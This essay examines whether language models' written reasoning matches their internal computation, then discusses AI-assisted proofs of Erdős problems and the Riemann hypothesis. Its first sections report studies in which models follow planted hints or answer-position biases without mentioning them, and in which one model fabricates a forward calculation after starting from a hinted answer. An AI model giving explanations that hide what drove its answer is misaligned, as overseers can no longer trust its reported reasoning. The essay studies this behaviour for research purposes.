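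### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test written reasoning by deliberately influencing a model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

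In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

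Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. In a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in the answer that followed.

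These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on whether the hint helps or harms. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a hint needs discussing only when it conflicts with the rest of the reasoning.

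Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint given with the question. Their hints included "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a wrong option. They also warn against searching for particular words, since a text can mention a hint that did not influence the reasoning.

The objection has some force, since a student who has glanced at the answer may still work through the problem, leaving working that is incomplete but not invented. In at least one case, however, a model did invent its working. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and traced its computation with the method they had used for 36 + 59. In its written answer, the model appeared to calculate a cosine of 0.8 and arrive at 4. The tracing showed that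 it had started from 4 and worked backwards to the 0.8 it needed. This is only one example, but it is stronger evidence than a missing acknowledgement, because the researchers could compare the text with the computation.

Probes also suggest that a hint often takes effect before the model starts writing. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written a word predicted this as well as a second language model that read the whole text.

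### Mazes solved with irrelevant steps

Valmeekam and colleagues asked whether the steps have to be correct to be useful. Ordinary prose is hard to check for this, so they trained small transformers on mazes, where a program can check every step. The training text recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell by adding its distance from the start to an estimate of its distance to the goal. For example, a cell that is 3 steps from the start and, ignoring walls, 5 from the goal scores 8. The algorithm always explores the lowest-scoring cell next.

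One network learned only from mazes and their solutions. For a second, the researchers added the correct search for each maze before its solution. For a third, they shuffled the searches, so that each maze came with the search for an unrelated maze.

On new mazes, the first network found a valid path 10.0% of the time, the second 79.9% and the third 83.3%, although none of the searches the third network wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. On a different type of maze, which looked more like a cave and could contain loops, the network trained on correct searches found a valid path 56.2% of the time, and the one trained on irrelevant searches did so 89.1% of the time.

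Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the steps more accurate either. It raised the success rate of the network trained on correct searches of cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of the network's correct solutions that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The check is strict, since one bad step in a search thousands of tokens long makes the whole search invalid. Still, a network that reaches the goal after an invalid search did not get there just by carrying out that search.

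Irrelevant text might help by letting the network do more computation, since each extra token brings another pass through the layers. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which models learned to write meaningless filler, such as dots, and then solved problems they had previously failed. Models probably have to learn to use filler this way. When Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of an ordinary assistant model with dots, its accuracy didn't improve.

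The maze experiment shows that text can help without being relevant, but not that models ignore relevant text. A network trained only on irrelevant searches would probably learn to disregard them, while one trained on correct searches might depend on them. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled only some of the searches, then recovered as they shuffled a larger share. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But accuracy would also dip if networks use the searches when most are correct, and the few irrelevant ones cause errors. The researchers report largely consistent results from fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion weights, so the effect isn't limited to networks trained only on mazes.

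### When the text does real work

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change that reasoning. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, the model used the altered figure and got 6%, even though 24% was still in the question. Because 6% wasn't one of the answer options, it chose 4.67%.

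Written reasoning didn't always show how a model reached its answer. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but under 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. It also raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found the same pattern with a newer method. They altered one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

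| Task | Normal accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The trend could have arisen because the alterations differed between tasks. To test this, Jia and Mu changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, as they had in the school maths, and 64.5% of the altered solutions ended in a wrong answer. Difficulty therefore matters far more than the kind of alteration. A small model trained to reason at length followed the altered steps less often.

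When its written reasoning on a school maths problem contained a wrong number, Gemma usually carried on with the right one and didn't comment on the error. Jia and Mu take this to mean the model ignores its own reasoning on easy problems. But a person who finds a 7 in their notes where the question has a 2 might also silently use the 2. The result shows that the model didn't need that line, though it may still rely on lines it can't check as easily.

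Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, without altering their text. At many points in the writing, they used a probe to predict the final answer, interrupted the model to make it answer at once, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On questions that mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the interrupted model were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text indicated an answer, so the deliberation that followed did little to determine it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the text grew.

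Stopping as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Changes of mind in the text also seem to reflect changes inside the model. Remarks such as "wait" and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the remark and the shift happened at the same moment.

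A probe may detect an answer that the model hasn't decided on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes between detecting the final answer and detecting the option the model is about to name. Interrupting the model helps address this problem, because a model that gives its final answer when stopped early evidently had enough to produce it. The paper also supports the view that models need the written reasoning to solve hard problems. On logic puzzles with five or seven objects, a probe applied before the model wrote anything identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

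### Reasoning in activations

Some models reason partly without words. A language model normally turns its last layer's activations into a word, which becomes its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped the word and fed the activations back in as the next input. Their method, Coconut, starts with a model trained on written reasoning steps. It replaces the first step with activations, then the first two, and so on, while the model learns to predict the remaining text.

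Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on questions that require following links between categories, such as "every A is a B". Each category may link to several others, and most of these links don't lead to the answer. A model that writes its steps has to name one link at a time, and it often ended up at the wrong category or invented a link. When they made Coconut switch to words partway through, it gave some probability to several possible next steps. They concluded that it represents many paths at once in its activations and gradually eliminates the wrong ones, which few people could do with more than a handful of paths.

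Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the analysis with controls. One control model had the same training as Coconut but received fixed placeholders instead of its own activations, and it showed the same apparent search. The researchers then removed the intermediate states and measured accuracy again. They also tested CODI, another method of reasoning in activations.

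| Model | Category links | Links, states removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, states removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

Coconut's answers hardly depended on the states in the category problems, where Hao and colleagues had seen a search, but they did in arithmetic. Earlier researchers had decoded partial arithmetic results from CODI's states and compared them to notes on a scratchpad. But Aswal and colleagues could also decode partial results from the control models, and as problems got longer, the order of the results matched the order of the steps less closely. So although the arithmetic states affect the answers, nobody has shown that they record a calculation step by step. These experiments used GPT-2, a small model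 from 2019, and larger models may use such states differently.

### By-product, working memory or reasoning

Some researchers think written reasoning is a by-product of training and that its meaning hardly matters. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), which draws on the maze experiments, suggests that the text may help only because it gives the model a consistent pattern to fit. Others think the model uses the text as working memory, so that on hard problems its content is part of the computation.

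The altered-step experiments suggest that models use written reasoning as working memory on hard problems, since changing a written step changes the answer. On easy questions, the text is more likely a by-product. But even when the text serves as working memory, it records results without showing how the model got each one. For example, a model can write 36 + 59 = 95 and use the 95 in later steps, even though its explanation of carrying the 1 is wrong.

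Barez and colleagues think written reasoning will always leave something out, because a transformer works along many routes at once while text presents one step after another. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, recognise the 8 times table and do the division at the same time. Deleting a step from the text often makes no difference because another route can supply the same result. The text can still be accurate at a coarser level if it gives the intermediate results that the answer depended on.

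Kempt and Lavie hold that simulated reasoning is reasoning. On their account, reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information, and a system can have this ability just by imitating how people think problems through. They see little reason to believe that the written reasoning describes a hidden symbolic process, so their view doesn't require the writing to match the system's activations accurately. They also accept that such reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

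This is a reasonable answer to whether models reason, but it explains less completely how they reason. It works best for hard problems, where the model needs the steps it writes. When DeepSeek-R1 could have given its answer at the start, the imitation of thinking that followed didn't produce the answer. The third maze network didn't imitate any reasoning about its maze.

### People's accounts of their own reasoning

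Like the split-brain and swapped-choice experiments described earlier, work published in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people's explanations of their decisions are often plausible but wrong. A shopper might give sensible reasons for choosing a product when something in the surroundings had influenced the choice. This is much like a model that defends option B without mentioning that B was always the right answer. If people's accounts are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to expect a model's to be better.

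Barez and colleagues reply that the higher standard is justified, partly because researchers can check a model's text against its activations. A model's written reasoning comes before its answer and can affect it, so it is closer to a person's rough working on paper than to a shopper's explanation of a choice already made. Psychologists could give people half-finished solutions with a planted error, as Jia and Mu did with models, and see how often they follow the error. None of these studies did this, so they don't show whether people rely on their written working more than models do.

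People don't seem to need words for reasoning either. Hao and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which language areas stayed largely inactive during reasoning tasks. Arthur cites evidence from patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, which suggests that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language. So a person who explains a deduction in words may also be translating it from some other form, and can leave things out or get them wrong.

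## Proofs found by AI in 2026

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached an answer. A proof doesn't need to show this, because a correct proof is deductive however it was found. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97, even if the person who found those factors guessed them. Philosophers of science distinguish discovery, which is how someone arrives at a claim, from justification, which is what shows the claim to be true.

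The search for a proof is rarely deductive, even for mathematicians. They guess, follow analogies, remember similar problems and discard most of what they try. A model's search should therefore be compared with a mathematician's search, not with a finished proof. The evidence for this comparison is limited because the mathematicians who studied the AI proofs of 2026 had the proofs, some of the written reasoning and their own knowledge of what people had tried, but did not examine the models' activations.

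### Numbers that don't divide each other

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed in 1966. It is number 1196 in an online collection of Erdős's problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price knew nothing about the problem's history and got the solution from a single prompt.

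The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, 4, 6 and 9 form a primitive set, but 4, 6 and 12 do not, because 4 divides 12. The prime numbers also form one. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set A by adding up a small amount for each member a:

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a)

Here log is the natural logarithm. For 4, 6 and 9, the total is 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.32. For all the primes, the total is about 1.64, and Jared Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set has a larger total.

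Small numbers contribute most, so the total should be lower if every member of the set is at least some large number x. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that the highest possible total falls to 1 as x grows. It can't fall any further, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose total approaches 1 as k increases. Before 2026, the best upper limit that anyone had proved for large x was about 1.399, also by Lichtman. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains*, give the new result:

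f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x)

The last term means the total exceeds 1 by at most a fixed multiple of 1/log x, which shrinks to zero as x grows.

### A random walk from 12

Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw proof was quite poor and that it took an expert to work out what it was trying to say. Lichtman, Terence Tao and six others then recast its idea as a random walk. The walk starts at a number n and divides by one of its divisors q, then does the same with the result, until it reaches 1. The probability of dividing by q is

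Λ(q) / log n

where Λ is the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. It equals log p if q is a prime p or a power of p, such as p² or p³, and zero otherwise. From 12, the walk has three possible first steps.

| Divide by | Λ | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 | 6 | 27.9% |
| 3 | log 3 | 4 | 44.2% |
| 4 | log 2 | 3 | 27.9% |

The walk never divides 12 by 6 or by 12, because neither is a power of a single prime. The three probabilities add up to one because log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log(2 × 3 × 2) = log 12. The probabilities add up to one for every n, because the sum contains one logarithm for each prime factor of n, counting repeats.

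Every number on the walk divides all the numbers before it. From 12, for instance, the walk might go to 4, then 2, then 1. No member of a primitive set divides another, so a walk can meet the set at most once, and the probabilities of meeting its members add up to at most one. For the primitive set {4, 6}, a walk from 12 meets 4 with probability 44.2% and 6 with probability 27.9%, for a total of 72.1%. The remaining walks go straight to 3 and miss both.

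To turn this into a limit on f(A), Alexeev and colleagues start walks at many numbers from x upwards and give each starting number a weight. They choose the weights so that the total weight passing through any number a in the range is exactly 1/(a log a). (This would be impossible if some weight had to be negative, and they prove that none does.) Since each walk meets A at most once, f(A) can't exceed the total starting weight. All of that weight eventually drops below x, where each number n receives at most about 1/(n log x) of it directly from above. The total is therefore at most about

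(1/log x) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x) ≈ (1/log x) × log x = 1.

The start-up Math Inc. used its own AI system to translate a version of the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

### Why experts had missed it

Earlier researchers had also used a walk of this kind without describing it as one. Alexeev and colleagues point out that much of the work since Erdős's first paper on the subject, in 1935, amounts to always dividing by the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. But this method applies equally to a broader class of sets for which the total can approach 1.78, so it could not have proved a limit of 1 by itself.

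Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Lichtman compared the solution to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". Chess players described AlphaZero's style in similar terms. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had started by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept the original terms and used a formula well known in related areas. Its proof still contained a link to probability, but the link became explicit only when people rewrote the proof as a walk.

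The proof seems to reflect wide knowledge without the field's habits more than a procedure that people don't have. It is a textbook fact that Λ summed over the divisors of n equals log n. Mathematicians understood the idea within days and used it for other results, including a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. A number theorist from a neighbouring area who had never read the earlier papers might have tried the same thing. Tao thinks the problem may have been easier than people expected and describes the obstacle as a kind of mental block.

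GPT-5.4 Pro doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it had presumably read many of the earlier papers and could have learned the same habits from them, just as models that had memorised riddles looked for tricks that weren't there. Perhaps training that rewards correct answers, however unconventional, weakened those habits. The model solved the problem eight times out of ten when the firm Arb Research tried it again, so the result was not a lucky guess.

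Researchers could test the explanation by giving the problem to good number theorists who don't know the literature on primitive sets. If many of them also started with Λ, the field's habits would explain most of the surprise. The example is also selected, because Price had been giving ChatGPT one Erdős problem after another. Castelvecchi notes that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature.

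### Points one unit apart

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture from 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface.

A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid does better, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point in the middle of the grid has 12 others at distance one, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős used such grids to get about

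n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls back towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays the same however large n gets. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain appears only for enormous numbers of points. A pattern of 1,345 points built in a similar way has 5,916 unit distances, while an ordinary grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

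### What the model did that people had not

Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and gave their opinions of it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many other number systems of this general type exist, and each has a degree, which is the number of dimensions its grid fills. The numbers a + bi have degree 2, so their grid is flat. A system of degree 20 has a grid in 20 dimensions, which has to be projected onto the plane.

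To improve on Erdős's result, the model kept the size of the region fixed and used number systems of ever higher degree. A person would naturally pick one other number system and use more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives exactly Erdős's result again, whichever system one picks, so people had no sign that changing the system could help.

A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and doubles the number of points at distance one from each point. After k steps there are n = 1,000^k points and roughly 1,000^k × 2^k pairs at distance one, which is about n^1.1. The exponent stays at 1.1 however large k gets. In practice, points usually become sparser as the degree rises, which can cancel the gain. The proof avoids this by using class field towers, infinite sequences of number systems in which the sparseness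 stays limited.

Much of the proof was already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with a stronger version of another property the proof requires. The step that produces many unit distances resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Other researchers had used grids from such towers to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new step was to apply systems of growing degree to a problem about points in the plane.

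Understanding AI concludes that the model introduced no genuinely new techniques. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and thinks it shows that models can have original ideas. These judgements are compatible, since a new combination of known techniques can be an original idea. Both are evidence against the view that the proof came from mathematics foreign to people.

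### Patience, breadth and short hints

Several people had come close to finding the proof. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture with a family of number systems whose degree stayed bounded. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but found that "very scary" because it takes a lot of time and often fails. Thomas Bloom thinks people missed the proof because a single mathematician was unlikely to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist in generalising the grid, and also know class field theory well enough to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a team with the nine authors' expertise had looked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying the model's.

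Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with extra weight for surprising hints. For the unit distance proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested another hint, to let the degree grow while keeping the primes involved small. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer list, because it combined several surprising ideas. On this view, the model did well on a problem that rewards breadth and patience, but it may not be able to find proofs that need many unexpected ideas.

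The models' results on the problem give some support for this. Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. OpenAI's internal model needed no hint but succeeded in only about half of its attempts, even with the largest budget. However, Gowers did not expect the limitation to last, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled six months later.

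Shankar reports that the model spent most of its written reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. At one point the model wrote that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A mathematician could have written the same note. But Gowers cautions that a lot of thinking may happen behind each written step, which is the usual limitation of written reasoning as evidence.

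Wood adds that a successful proof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have one. Without knowing about those failures, we can't tell how efficiently the model searched. The human side of the comparison is also unclear. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, told Castelvecchi that we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a standard formula predicts about 78,628. The difference, 130, is well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, implies that as we count primes up to larger numbers, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. Formally, the hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from a known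 family of trivial zeros.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by finding a polynomial that is zero several times over at each solution. For example, the polynomial (x − 2)³ is zero three times at 2. A polynomial of degree 30 has at most 30 zeros counted in this way, so if it is zero three times at every solution, there are at most ten solutions.

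Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge credits Claude with this decisive idea and most of the technical mastery. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

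By this account, Alpöge chose the direction by analogy with a solved problem, and Claude made the conceptual leap needed to apply the analogy. The account is one collaborator's recollection, and a full record of the conversations would be better evidence. But Alpöge gave Claude much of the credit despite having an obvious reason to claim more for himself.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages. The first uses number theory to establish an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would make such a sum exceed the bound, so there are no zeros there. The third concludes that there are none to the left either, because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs. This is an ordinary proof by contradiction, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the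 bound, which draws on so many parts of number theory that few people, if any, know them all well.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments, but no paper that people could read in the usual way. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

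Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernel accepted every file, that a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Maier points out that the kernels must be correct and that the formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Several independent kernels agreed, and mathematicians read the definitions by hand, so the hypothesis is proved, by a deduction more explicit than almost any that people have written.

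Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that also passed Rubinstein's checks. It has 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Nearly all of the original was therefore unnecessary, so its length is poor evidence that the reasoning was beyond people. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) recounts in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that he had deliberately made the work long. The real figure was about 60,000 pages.

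Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Spectators could see the whole move and argue about it immediately, but according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end two days after Alpöge's announcement.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

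The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a result lacks what makes a proof valuable. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through it themselves. To do this, it must be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. Until recently, mathematicians could treat a fully formal proof as the ideal version of an intelligible one. Now that machines can produce formal proofs that nobody understands, De Toffoli and Duede think the ideal needs to change so that a proof provides insight as well as certainty.

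Many mathematicians share the concern behind this. Jeremy Avigad told Castelvecchi that people need to stay involved because the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The argument is convincing about understanding but less so about belief. Someone who runs the Lean check relies on a computer, but doesn't have to trust Claude or Anthropic, and can repeat the check with a different kernel. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that published proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own specialities. The Lean proof therefore gives better reason to believe its theorem than most published proofs do, though it explains far less.

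It would also be odd to make intelligibility part of the definition of a proof, because an argument could then become a proof just by being explained better, with no change to its steps. It is simpler to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved but not yet understood.

One reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that long or badly explained proofs can be shortened and clarified, as happened with both of Erdős's problems. Experts turned GPT-5.4 Pro's badly written proof into an argument of a page or two. The nine mathematicians found that the construction by OpenAI's model was needlessly subtle, and Sawin simplified it by using one prime instead of many. But those proofs were already fairly short. Sernau's version of the Riemann hypothesis proof has far less code than the original, but shorter code is not necessarily easier to understand. The "readable" edition that Sernau and colleagues also posted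 is about four times as long as the compact one.

Mathematicians have started to write accounts of the proof for human readers, but these are incomplete. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working draft, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling on the weighted sums and reduces that ceiling to 13 further statements, but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

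Both written accounts stop at the same difficult stage, so most of what people can now read was already familiar. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting proofs, until each result has, in words McBurnett quotes, "its right proof rather than its first proof". By early December, mathematicians had spent only two weeks on this proof. If they still can't explain the ceiling after years of work, the reply that exposition can be improved will look much weaker.
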